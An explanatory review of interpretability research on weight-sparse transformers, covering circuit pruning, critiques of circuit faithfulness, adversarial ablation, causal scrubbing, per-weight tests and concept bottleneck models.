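One component, a table that scores how likely each token is to follow the current one, stays dense. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs, and it is easy to read because each entry concerns just two tokens. The rule also doesn't directly limit how many residual stream channels are active, only how many each neuron reads from or writes to.

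### Searching for a small circuit

A network with few connections could still use them in a confusing way. To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of Python code. In one, it has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and in another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a string or a set. The researchers then pruned the model separately for each task.

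They count nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

The search gives each node *i* an adjustable number τ<sub>*i*</sub>. If it is positive the node stays, and if it is negative the software replaces the node's activation with its average over the training data. The model's weights don't change. The search minimises

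$$L(\tau) = L_{\text{task}}(\tau) + \alpha \sum_i H(\tau_i)$$

where *H* is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so that the sum counts the surviving nodes, and α sets how heavily size counts. Because *H* jumps from 0 to 1, its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. The software therefore uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. After the search, it picks the number of nodes that just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. It also rescales the circuit's final outputs, since small circuits tend to be over- or underconfident. Gao and colleagues ran this search 256 times for each model and task to find good settings.

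The readability score is the number of edges in the resulting circuit, averaged over the tasks with a geometric mean. At the same loss on ordinary Python code, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than a dense model's.

The small size of the circuits is better evidence of interpretability than the number of zero weights, because training imposed only the zeros. The training loss doesn't refer to the 20 tasks or to circuits, so a sparse model could in principle have used a large part of its network for each task.

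Two things weaken it. The first is that circuit size is measured in edges. If ten channels feed ten neurons in a dense model, there are 100 edges between them. If a sparse model used the same twenty nodes but only one connection in five was nonzero, it would have 20 edges, and its circuit would count as five times smaller despite having just as many nodes. Fewer edges do make a circuit easier to read, but some of the reduction is automatic. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* is a replication that counted nodes instead. It still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of its three tasks, though it mainly disputes that such circuits describe the full model.

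Circuit size also influenced the design, because Gao and colleagues compared versions of their method partly by that score. They left a bug in the schedule that tightens the limit because fixing it made both the loss and the readability very slightly worse. Circuit size is therefore not a fully held-out measure by the standard used for detectors. Such choices probably explain little of a 16-fold difference, but they would matter more if developers spent years improving the same score.

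In a further test, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers ablated only the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, and performance on the task collapsed. The search continues until the circuit reaches the target loss, so the circuit is guaranteed to be sufficient for its task. But the search doesn't select for necessity, so a circuit assembled from parts the model doesn't normally use for the task could well have failed this test.

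### Trading performance for readability

In a network of fixed size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same both lowers the loss and makes circuits smaller. The wider network has more places to put the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron.

Training for longer doesn't have the same benefit. It lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger. The constraint fixes the number of connections, but with more training the model appears to use them in ways that improve prediction and make the circuits harder to read. A developer who needed the best possible model would therefore have a reason to keep training past the point where it was most readable.

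There is also some evidence that information moves from the connections into the activations as weights become sparser. Gao and colleagues tested whether each node in a circuit could work as a simple switch by forcing it to take one of two values and measuring how much performance on the task fell. If a node fails this test, a reader has to explain what its different strengths mean as well as when it is on. In networks of a given size, nodes generally passed more easily when the model had more nonzero weights, the opposite of the result for circuit size.

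One explanation is that when a network has very few connections, each must carry more information. The results were very noisy, so the effect may not replicate. But it resembles leakage, and a developer who judged models only by the number of edges would see it as an improvement.

### How a model closes a string

Circuit size is only a proxy for understanding, so Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand. They chose tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

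The smallest is the string-closing circuit outlined earlier, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its copying step uses attention. In an attention head, every token has a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the current token's query *q* by the key *k* of each token so far, turns the products into shares with a softmax, and adds up the values *v* in those proportions:

$$\text{output} = \sum_s \frac{e^{q k_s}}{\sum_r e^{q k_r}}\, v_s$$

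In this model's vocabulary, an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it form one token. The circuit's two detectors are neurons in the first MLP that respond to this token. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value.

Suppose the key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens, and the query is 1. The opening mark then gets a share of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 10), or 98%. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are 0, the head's output is +0.98 or −0.98. The sign determines which closing mark the model predicts. (The numbers are illustrative, but the steps are those of the circuit.)

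This account assumes that the query is always the same. To check, the researchers replaced the query with a constant across the whole training distribution, which raised the loss by 0.000026 nats. Setting the query to zero raised the loss by 0.000147 nats, so the constant preserves about four-fifths of what the query contributes. The rest may come from text outside the task, where the same head could be doing something else.

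The four main components are the two neurons, the channel for queries and keys, and the channel for values. Together they have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Someone could inspect all 41, which would hardly be possible for four components of a dense model. Some of the circuit's nodes also keep a single meaning across all the training data. For example, one is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked that example because it is unusually clean.

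The other two circuits are less tidy:

| Task | Components in the account | Their edges to the rest of the network | How sure the researchers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | Confident |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out | Reasonably confident |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | They "believe" the account |

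In the last of these, the model must track whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its value. When the name appears again, a second head uses the copied name to find that place and copies the type forward. OpenAI describes such explanations as partial, but says they can still be used to predict what the model does.

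### A prediction about long lists

The bracket circuit determines whether the model ends a list with `]` or `]]`. A flat list such as `[1, 2` needs one closing bracket, while the last row of a nested list such as `[[1, 2], [3, 4` needs two.

Each opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head with a query close to zero then attends about equally to every token so far, so it averages the detector's activation over the text. Its output is proportional to *B*/*n*, where *B* is the number of opening brackets and *n* is the number of tokens. Gao and colleagues call the channel that holds this value "list depth". A second attention head uses this value as a query and compares it with a fixed threshold. Above the threshold, the model predicts `]]`.

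On this account, the channel measures how common opening brackets are, rather than depth, as its label implies. The two go together in typical lists. Gao and colleagues predicted two ways this shortcut would fail and tested both.

The table gives a worked example of this with invented numbers. In it, the share that the second head gives to nested lists is σ(30*B*/*n* − 3), so the threshold is one opening bracket in ten tokens.

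| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Share | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested list | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.95 | `]]`, correct |
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.18 | `]`, correct |
| Nested list with much longer rows | 3 | 60 | 0.05 | 0.18 | `]`, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment containing five opening brackets | 6 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.95 | `]]`, wrong |

The model made both errors. It closed a flat list twice when a comment before the list contained unmatched brackets, and it closed nested lists only once when they were very long. The long-list test used the full model, not only the circuit, and the errors tracked the strength of the "list depth" channel.

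This is the strongest evidence in the paper. The search for the circuit used neither long lists nor misleading comments, so the test was held out, unlike circuit size. The test also concerned the behaviour of the whole model, so a convenient choice of what to ablate couldn't make the result look right.

The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the errors would have been if the account were wrong. A small model might fail on long lists for many reasons, so that failure alone would be moderate evidence. But losing track of distant brackets would not obviously cause a model to add an extra closing bracket after a misleading comment. The same formula predicts both errors, even though they are in opposite directions, and few rival explanations would.

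Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists. Gao and colleagues conclude from this that the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse models. If the dense models use the same shortcut, then studying a readable model has taught us something about an unreadable one. But long lists may simply be hard for any small model, which would make the original prediction easier to get right. Looking for the same average inside the dense models would help distinguish these two explanations.

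The simple account also leaves out a lot. To reach it, the researchers removed some components that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, so they checked the cases where they used it. One removed component amplifies the "list depth" channel. Deleting it raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004 nats, while replacing it with a simple multiple of the earlier signal raised the loss by only 0.0007, so most but not all of its effect was redundant. The parts they left out have over four times as many edges to the rest of the network as the parts they described.

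Outsiders can check this, because OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* contains the weights of the model with the bracket and variable circuits.

### What individual weights do

Three circuits chosen for their simplicity are weak evidence about the rest of a model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers and asked whether a short description could predict when each one matters.

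They ablated one weight at a time and found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". To test a rule, they ablated the weight only where the rule did not apply, and then only where it did.

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss by 0.0008, a recovery of 0.8. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss by 0.0002, a recovery of 0.2. The rule's score is the smaller of the first recovery and 1 minus the second, which are both 0.8 here. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The second condition excludes rules so broad that they would always succeed.

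The strictest version of the test rescored each rule on ten new samples of text and required a reliably high average:

| Model | Interpretable on the original text | Reliably interpretable on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37% | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21% | 10% |
| Dense model with the same architecture | 13% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12% | 0.4% |

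The middle two rows give the fairest comparison because those models differ mainly in sparsity. Nobody designed the models to score well on this test, so the result independently supports the claim that weight sparsity makes a network more readable. The test also avoids the main weakness of the SoLU study, because a rule has to account for a weight's effect on predictions throughout the text, not only in strong examples.

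The test also shows how much remains unexplained. About 85% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model fail it. Many of these have almost no effect on the loss, but even among the weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter pass. And a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases.

### The researchers' own doubts

Gao and colleagues compare their circuits with a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, and they don't claim that the circuits are fully faithful. Under causal scrubbing, replacing a node's activation with another that has the same meaning according to the explanation should not change the result. If the node is irrelevant according to the explanation, the same should hold for any value its activation takes on ordinary text.

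The circuits meet the first demand for some tasks but not others, because so many nodes carry information in how strongly they activate. For the second demand, the researchers only held nodes at their average activation, which is an easier test than giving them random values from their usual range. If a node's activation swings between −1 and 1 and averages 0, holding it at 0 could leave a task unharmed, while random values from that range would disrupt it. Early experiments suggested that the full second demand, even on its own, was much harder to meet.

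They did not use activation patching, a common alternative that copies activations between two similar prompts, because it can miss steps that the prompts share. In the task about a variable's type, each pair of prompts uses the same variable name, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. Patching gave better scores in early experiments, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying.

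Many nodes in these models remain polysemantic, particularly in circuits for harder tasks. Concepts are often still spread over a few nodes that also do other work, though much less so than in dense models. A small amount of superposition may be useful, in which case training will keep producing it. The networks may also be too narrow, since they have thousands of units, while sparse autoencoders often have millions.

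Finally, the researchers question the score, because a compact circuit for a known task is not the same as a network that people understand. To find the circuit, they had to know which task to look for and have examples of it. They are optimistic that someone could find the string circuit without examples by following its 41 edges, but they think this would be difficult for the bracket circuit, which has some 1,500. An inspector looking for unknown misbehaviour would have to work without examples, and none of the 20 tasks involved misbehaviour. The experiments therefore don't show how much more often people would catch a flawed model if it were sparse.

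Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Gao and colleagues' forum summary of the work by asking how the method would cope with larger circuits, since those behind a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues raise a similar worry in the paper. They write that some abilities may have no simple description, and that even if everything goes well, circuits for complex behaviour would be huge and people would probably need other AI systems to help understand them.

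### Why the method is so expensive

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Even a network with one-thousandth of the connections can take a lot of compute, because graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits that do this are about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose ones, which can handle scattered nonzero weights. The simplest approach is to use the fast circuits and multiply all the zeros too.

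Training is inefficient in other ways. Choosing which weights to keep at each step requires a gradient for every weight, including the 999 in 1,000 that are zero. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, and discarding those for the zeros made training worse. Starting from a dense network improves the final model, but the early steps then save no computation. Many neurons also end up permanently inactive.

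Gao and colleagues expect better software to recover some of this lost efficiency, but they don't expect sparse models to match dense ones, because even a chip built for scattered weights would need extra space for wiring. They conclude that developers are unlikely ever to train a leading model this way.

The researchers also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues repeated this warning in their 2026 abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, and Barez and colleagues describe both scaling and cost as unsolved problems.

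Gao and colleagues therefore hope to build a fully readable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They would use it to learn what kinds of circuit to look for in stronger models, not to replace today's models. *an ambitious vision for interpretability* defends the broader goal of understanding networks completely, arguing that complete understanding makes it much easier to tell which of several hypotheses is right when they all fit the same behaviour.

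This plan works only if sparse and dense models solve problems in similar ways. So far the evidence for this similarity is indirect. The same tokens tend to be easy or hard for both kinds of model to predict, to about the same degree as for two dense models trained from different random starting points. But models can make similar errors for different reasons.

### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between corresponding layers. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back.

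Besides predicting text, the pair must meet two conditions. Each translation should be close to the other model's actual activations. When a computation starts in one model and crosses a bridge to finish in the other, the predictions should match those of the dense model. With *L* layers there are 2<sup>*L*</sup> ways to mix the two models, so the researchers trained only on mixtures that cross once.

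They could then change a readable channel in the sparse model and apply the translated change to the dense one. If the channel's activation is *a* on the given prompt and *a*′ on a contrasting prompt, the change to the dense model's activations is

$$\Delta h = s\,(a' - a)\, r$$

where *r* is the channel's row in the bridge (after a correction for scale) and *s* runs from 0 for no change to 1 for the full change.

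In one demonstration, the sparse model had a channel for the type of quotation mark. The researchers gave the dense model a double-quoted string and shifted its activations as though the string were single-quoted, which steeply raised the probability that it would close the string with a single quotation mark. The other demonstration used a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as `if` or `while`, which end in a colon. The line `return True` doesn't end in a colon, but the translated change made the dense model more likely to predict one there, though the effect was weaker than in the first demonstration.

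These results show that the translated directions affect the dense model in the expected way, but not that the dense model has the same circuit. Training rewarded part of this success, but did not directly reward the effect of changing one channel by itself. The dense model had to make correct predictions from translated activations, including those for single-quoted strings. Gao and colleagues chose both channels by hand and call the results preliminary.

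If bridges work more generally, they could reduce the work involved, because a developer could train a sparse partner for only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests, without having to explain the whole dense model. But the developer would have to rely on the bridge as well as the sparse model, and any of the dense model's activity that the bridge ignored would be missing from the sparse model.

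### Cheaper routes to sparse connections

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a finished dense model and approximate each weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

The product introduces a new set of units between *A* and *B*. Each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and researchers can ablate it like any other unit.

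Researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2 with sparse ones, which gave a loss of 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero weights, without adding any, lowered the loss to 3.44. A model they trained to be sparse from the start, with about the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. Training that model took 2.9 billion tokens of text, about 140 times the 21 million used for the replacement.

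A developer who already has a dense model does need less training, but the 21 million tokens don't include the text that GPT-2 was originally trained on. The models also keep about one weight in three, compared with one in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can reach extreme sparsity with little training. In tests on a much larger model, with 27 billion weights, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix. They also caution against assuming that each new unit works independently or has one meaning.

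Another option that takes little compute is to add attention gates to existing models, as Draye and colleagues did. The gates reduced the number of edges in some circuits by a factor of up to 100, but they leave the weights dense.

Ordinary models may also be easier to read than the case for sparse training suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a dense model made verbs agree with their subjects. When the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps. None of this required extra training. A circuit of 100 neurons is much harder to follow than one with 12 nodes, and each of the 100 neurons still has thousands of connections. But if methods like this keep improving, a developer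 will need a stronger reason to pay 100 times as much for a model with sparse weights.

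## Testing whether the small circuits describe the full model

Gao and colleagues' search finds a few nodes that can perform a task while every other node is held at its average value, but the full model may perform the task in another way. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori repeated the experiment on new tasks and then looked for places where the circuit and the full model disagree.

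Drori trained four two-layer models on two billion tokens of children's stories. One was dense, and the other three were sparse, with between 1 in 500 and 1 in 64 weights nonzero. The models had three tasks. In the first, the model chooses "he" or "she" after a name ("when leo ran to the beach, he"). In the second, it chooses "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names ("when leo went to the shop, mia urged him"). In the third, it chooses whether to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

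The main result largely held on both pronoun tasks, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

### Four disagreements

Drori gave the search a task the model had no reason to have learned. The required next word was "is" after a male name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is", and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of over 95% for the required word. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

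The search can therefore find a circuit for something the model doesn't do. Drori considers the difference in size somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows in advance how many nodes a real task should need, so a 30-node circuit for an unfamiliar behaviour could describe something the model does or something it doesn't. Part of the nonsense circuit is probably genuine, since it has to detect the name's gender, which the model already does. Only the link from gender to the odd words would then be an artefact.

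The second difference between the circuit and the full model is in attention. On the real pronoun task, one head of the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes for this head, so there the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. In a sentence of seven tokens, the name gets one-seventh of the attention, and the other six tokens contribute almost nothing. Someone who relied on the circuit would wrongly conclude that the full model averages over the whole sentence rather than looking up the name.

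A node can also have a different meaning in the pruned circuit than in the full model. In the circuit for two names, one node is negative on female names, but in the full model it is positive on male names. Pruning can cause this by removing some of a node's inputs. Suppose a node receives −2 from one input on female names and +2 from another on all names. In the full model, the node is 0 on female names and +2 on male names. If pruning removes the second input, the node becomes −2 on female names and 0 on male names.

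In that case the node at least distinguishes the genders in both the circuit and the full model. The match is worse in Drori's other two examples. One node's activation on the last token indicates the first name's gender in the circuit, but doesn't depend on that name in the full model. Another node detects questions in the circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence was a question.

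The last disagreement is about behaviour. Drori pruned on sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so the right pronoun could be found either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. These rules differ on same-gender sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", where the first gives "him" and the second "her". The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender sentences and 81% of same-gender ones, so it can't have been relying on the second rule.

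Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences, as the second rule would. Adding same-gender sentences to the pruning data would have excluded this rule, but only because Drori had already thought of it. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit passed a similar test by correctly predicting the full model's errors on unusual lists. The search can find both faithful and unfaithful circuits, and its score doesn't distinguish them.

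### Why the search finds circuits the model doesn't use

The search minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node. Neither term compares the circuit with the full model, so keeping nodes that push the output away from the right answer does not reduce this total.

Suppose four nodes add +3, +3, −4 and −1 to the model's score for the right word. The total is 1, and if there are only two possible words, the right one gets a probability of σ(1), or 73%. If a search keeps only the first node, the resulting circuit gets a score of 3 and a probability of 95%. This circuit is smaller than the model and better at the task, but it omits most of what determined the model's answer. The search also has a huge number of circuits to choose from, since a network with 10,000 nodes contains more than 10<sup>87</sup> different sets of 30. Drori's suspicion came from earlier work in which similar searches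 had found parts of *untrained* networks with random weights that did well on image tasks.

The final LayerNorm makes small circuits look even better. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right word, for a total of 2, and the activations have a typical size of 10. LayerNorm divides by that size, which leaves 0.2. A circuit with only two of the 20 nodes adds 0.2, but pruning has reduced the typical size to 1, so the result is still 0.2. Dividing by 1 instead of 10 gives two nodes the same effect as 20, much as LayerNorm restored faint activations in the SoLU models.

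When Drori fixed LayerNorm's divisor at its value in the full model, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. In the example, the two nodes would then contribute only 0.02. But larger circuits weren't always more faithful. Freezing the divisor improved performance on same-gender sentences in a model with 3,072 channels but worsened it in one with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and suggests luck may have played a part, because all 100 runs for a given model and task shared one set of tuned settings.

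### What this means for sparse training

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but that the results have little bearing on whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. The claim that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller comes from that method, so Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

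The criticism also applies more directly to Drori's circuits than to Gao and colleagues'. Drori set the discarded nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues had done. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have been more faithful, at the price of about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. This is Goodhart's law at work in the analysis, since a researcher who wanted small circuits chose a procedure for making them small. (One commenter had generally found that averages gave the smaller circuits, so the effect may depend on the models.)

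Finding an automatic measure of faithfulness is hard. Drori ranked nodes by how much ablating each one hurt task performance, then counted how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active on almost every input, and Drori suspects that they merely keep activations in their usual range.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) made a stricter comparison, though on image classifiers that were made sparse only after training. Zhang asked each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, stopped LayerNorm from amplifying what remained after the rest of the model was removed, and compared circuits that matched their models equally well. Circuits for single classes took up about 15% of the nodes in the dense model, and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in the main set of sparse models. The sparse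 models' circuits contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because those models had fewer weights throughout. Without the limit on LayerNorm, the sparse models' circuits would have looked smaller.

Those networks had 70% or 90% of their weights removed, whereas Gao and colleagues' models were trained from the start to use as few as one in 1,000. The result therefore doesn't contradict theirs, but it shows that a sparse network need not have simpler circuits than a dense one, and that the choice of search method can change which of the two appears simpler.

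### Removing other combinations of nodes

If the nodes outside a circuit don't matter for the task, it should be possible to remove any combination of them without hurting performance on the task. The usual search only tests removing them all at once. A commenter on Drori's post suggested removing random combinations instead, or using a second, adversarial optimisation to find the most damaging one. This optimisation adjusts the strength of every node outside the circuit, using the gradient to raise the loss as far as possible.

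In the example with four nodes, the circuit was the first +3. Restoring the other three nodes at random strengths between 0 and 1 gives an average score of 3 + ½(3 − 4 − 1) = 2, so the circuit still looks good. The adversary removes the other +3 and restores the −4 and −1. The score falls to −2 and the probability of the right word falls to 12%, which exposes the cancellation.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried this on an ordinary dense model with 67 million weights. They first split its weight matrices into about 10,000 active parts, each reading one direction in the activations and writing another. They then looked for the parts that make the model continue "The princess lost" with "her". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and the table shows how this probability changes with three versions of the search.

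| Search tested by | Parts kept | Others removed | Others at random strengths | Others set by adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing all the others | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Under 0.0005 |
| Random strengths | 14 | – | – | Under 0.0005 |
| Random strengths and adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six parts carry the femaleness of "princess" to the next token, and the other two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Nearly the same parts are the strongest routes in the larger circuit, so this simple explanation isn't false, but it leaves out most of the computation, including the parts that suppress other continuations. Bushnaq and colleagues believe most earlier circuits found by learned masks probably have the same fault.

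Even the 150 parts do not fully describe the model. With everything else removed, they give "her" a probability of 1.000, compared with 0.586 in the full model. This search penalised a low probability for "her" but not a high one, so it could still leave out parts that make the model less certain. Comparing all the circuit's predictions with the full model's would be a stricter test.

Nobody has a principled way to decide how strong the adversary should be. A very strong one can combine tiny, normally harmless effects until even a good explanation fails. When Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary take 20 steps against their decomposition of the whole model, the KL divergence between the decomposition's predictions and the original model's was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 320 steps it was 40.2. They suggest requiring robustness only against ablations that researchers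 might realistically perform. A developer who wanted small circuits could then get them by choosing a weak adversary, so the strength needs to be fixed before anyone sees the results.

An adversary can also search for inputs on which a circuit differs most from the full model. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits from ordinary language models this way. Two of the three failed to match the full model even on harmless inputs from their own task, so this weakness isn't limited to sparse models.

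Drori expected attribution graphs, which trace how much each unit influences later ones, to be more faithful, because researchers don't prune them directly for task loss. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a different way they can fail. In a toy model with a known circuit of several steps, a tool often used to build such graphs replaced the circuit with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produced the same behaviour.

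### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

Gao and colleagues' circuits only partly meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which also tests claims about the nodes inside the circuit. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced the method with the example of a model that receives several numbers. If node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, as someone might claim, then its activations when that number is 5 and when it is 8 should be interchangeable. The tester makes every swap allowed under the explanation, working from the output back to the input, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

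The test replaces the activations of nodes the explanation leaves out with their activations on random inputs, which is harder to pass than replacing them with their averages, as Gao and colleagues do. Suppose an explanation of the pronoun task contains a single node, which adds 3 to the score of the right pronoun, and the nodes it leaves out add another 2. Averaged over equal numbers of male and female names, the omitted nodes favour neither pronoun, so fixing them at their averages leaves a score of 3 and gives the right pronoun a probability of 95%. If their activations instead come from random sentences, the score is 5 half the time and 1 the other half, and the average loss is about three times as high.

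Explanations that looked convincing did badly on this test. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated sequences, predicting B after A if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. Redwood Research found that the simple account of these heads preserved only 35% of a small model's performance on suitable text. The researchers raised this to 86% by adding more routes for information to the account. Their most detailed account of another small model, which checks whether brackets balance, preserved 72% of its performance.

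Causal scrubbing can also accept a wrong explanation, because it cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. In Drori's opposite-gender sentences, a node that tracks the first name's gender could be labeled "opposite of the second name's gender" and still pass, unless the explanation also specified which word the node reads. Redwood Research warns that omitting nodes that make the right answer less likely can make an explanation look better than it is, and suggests letting an adversary add whatever the explanation leaves out.

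Drori thinks causal scrubbing is on the right track but may be too strict. One of the test's creators later said that the team gave up interpretability research within months because of the poor scores. In that creator's view, part of the reason few others adopted the test is that it makes their explanations look bad. This incentive is a problem whether or not the test is too strict, because researchers who choose their own tests have a reason to prefer lenient ones.

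### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study individual weights instead of searching for a circuit. They ablate one weight at a time, so there is no large set of removed nodes whose effects could cancel, and they don't have to choose a task in advance. But if two weights do the same job, the method may miss both, because removing either one may change nothing.

The comparison of sparse and dense models is more reliable than the exact share of weights found to be interpretable. Using four different language models to write the rules changed that share by up to about 30 percentage points, but it was always higher for the sparse models. The high scores are unlikely to be due to chance. A rule that applied to a random share of the text would recover about that share of the weight's effect. Rules may cover at most half of the text, so such a rule would score about 0.5 at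 best, below the pass mark of 0.75.

The researchers also checked how much a weight's score depended on the sample of text. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted across new samples. In Pythia-70m, the ordinary dense model, only 47% persisted, so about half of the variation was noise.

Summaries of the study give different numbers. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract of the work, reports that 35% and 17% of nonzero weights passed on a single new sample in the two sparse models, compared with 9% and 5% in the dense ones. The lower rates given earlier come from the stricter test on ten samples. The full paper's abstract gives 12–31%, which matches neither set of results.

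Studying weights can also show what a label for a whole neuron leaves out. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect speech verbs such as "whispered". Of the 20 input weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined, six raise its activation on speech verbs, but three lower it on verbs such as "thought", and seven respond to punctuation. Some of these descriptions fell below the pass mark, so the breakdown is tentative. But a search that kept only the six speech-verb weights could make the neuron detect something different, as happened to the nodes in Drori's circuits.

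Some weights may fail only because the permitted rules are too simple. One weight in the string-closing circuit matters where a string is still open, which the current token alone doesn't show. Its best score was −0.98 with rules limited to that token, and 0.83 with rules that could also use up to eight previous tokens. Most of the rules still only recognise particular tokens, and the rule language can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". So the true share of weights with a simple description could be higher than the study found.

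But the test covers only MLP weights and text similar to the training data. Someone looking for deception would need descriptions of conditions much more abstract than a nearby quotation mark.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that developers could train models to increase the share of interpretable weights. The share would then no longer be independent evidence of readability. Training for it would favour weights that respond to single tokens, and could move computation that is harder to describe into attention or spread it over many weights whose individual effects are too small to measure.

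## Models that must reason through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, people name the concepts before training, whereas even in a sparse network they have to work out afterwards what each unit or weight means. The model scores its input on each named concept and computes its answer from those scores alone. The idea is older than modern neural networks, and *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed that it could work with them.

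"Concept Bottleneck Models" (2020) describes a model that grades arthritis in knee x-rays. It scores ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and a small second network turns the ten scores into a grade. A doctor who thinks the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that score and see how the grade changes. Another model in the paper identifies 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

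### The concept loss and three ways to train

Call the part that scores the concepts *g* and the part that computes the answer *f*. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept}}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

where *y* is the correct answer, *c<sub>j</sub>* is the correct label for concept *j*, and λ sets how heavily the concepts count. With λ at zero this is an ordinary network.

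In sequential training, the developer trains *g* on the concept labels alone, freezes it, and then trains *f* on *g*'s scores. In independent training, the developer trains *f* on the correct concept labels instead, and *f* receives *g*'s scores only when the model is in use.

| Training | Error in x-ray grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
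| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |

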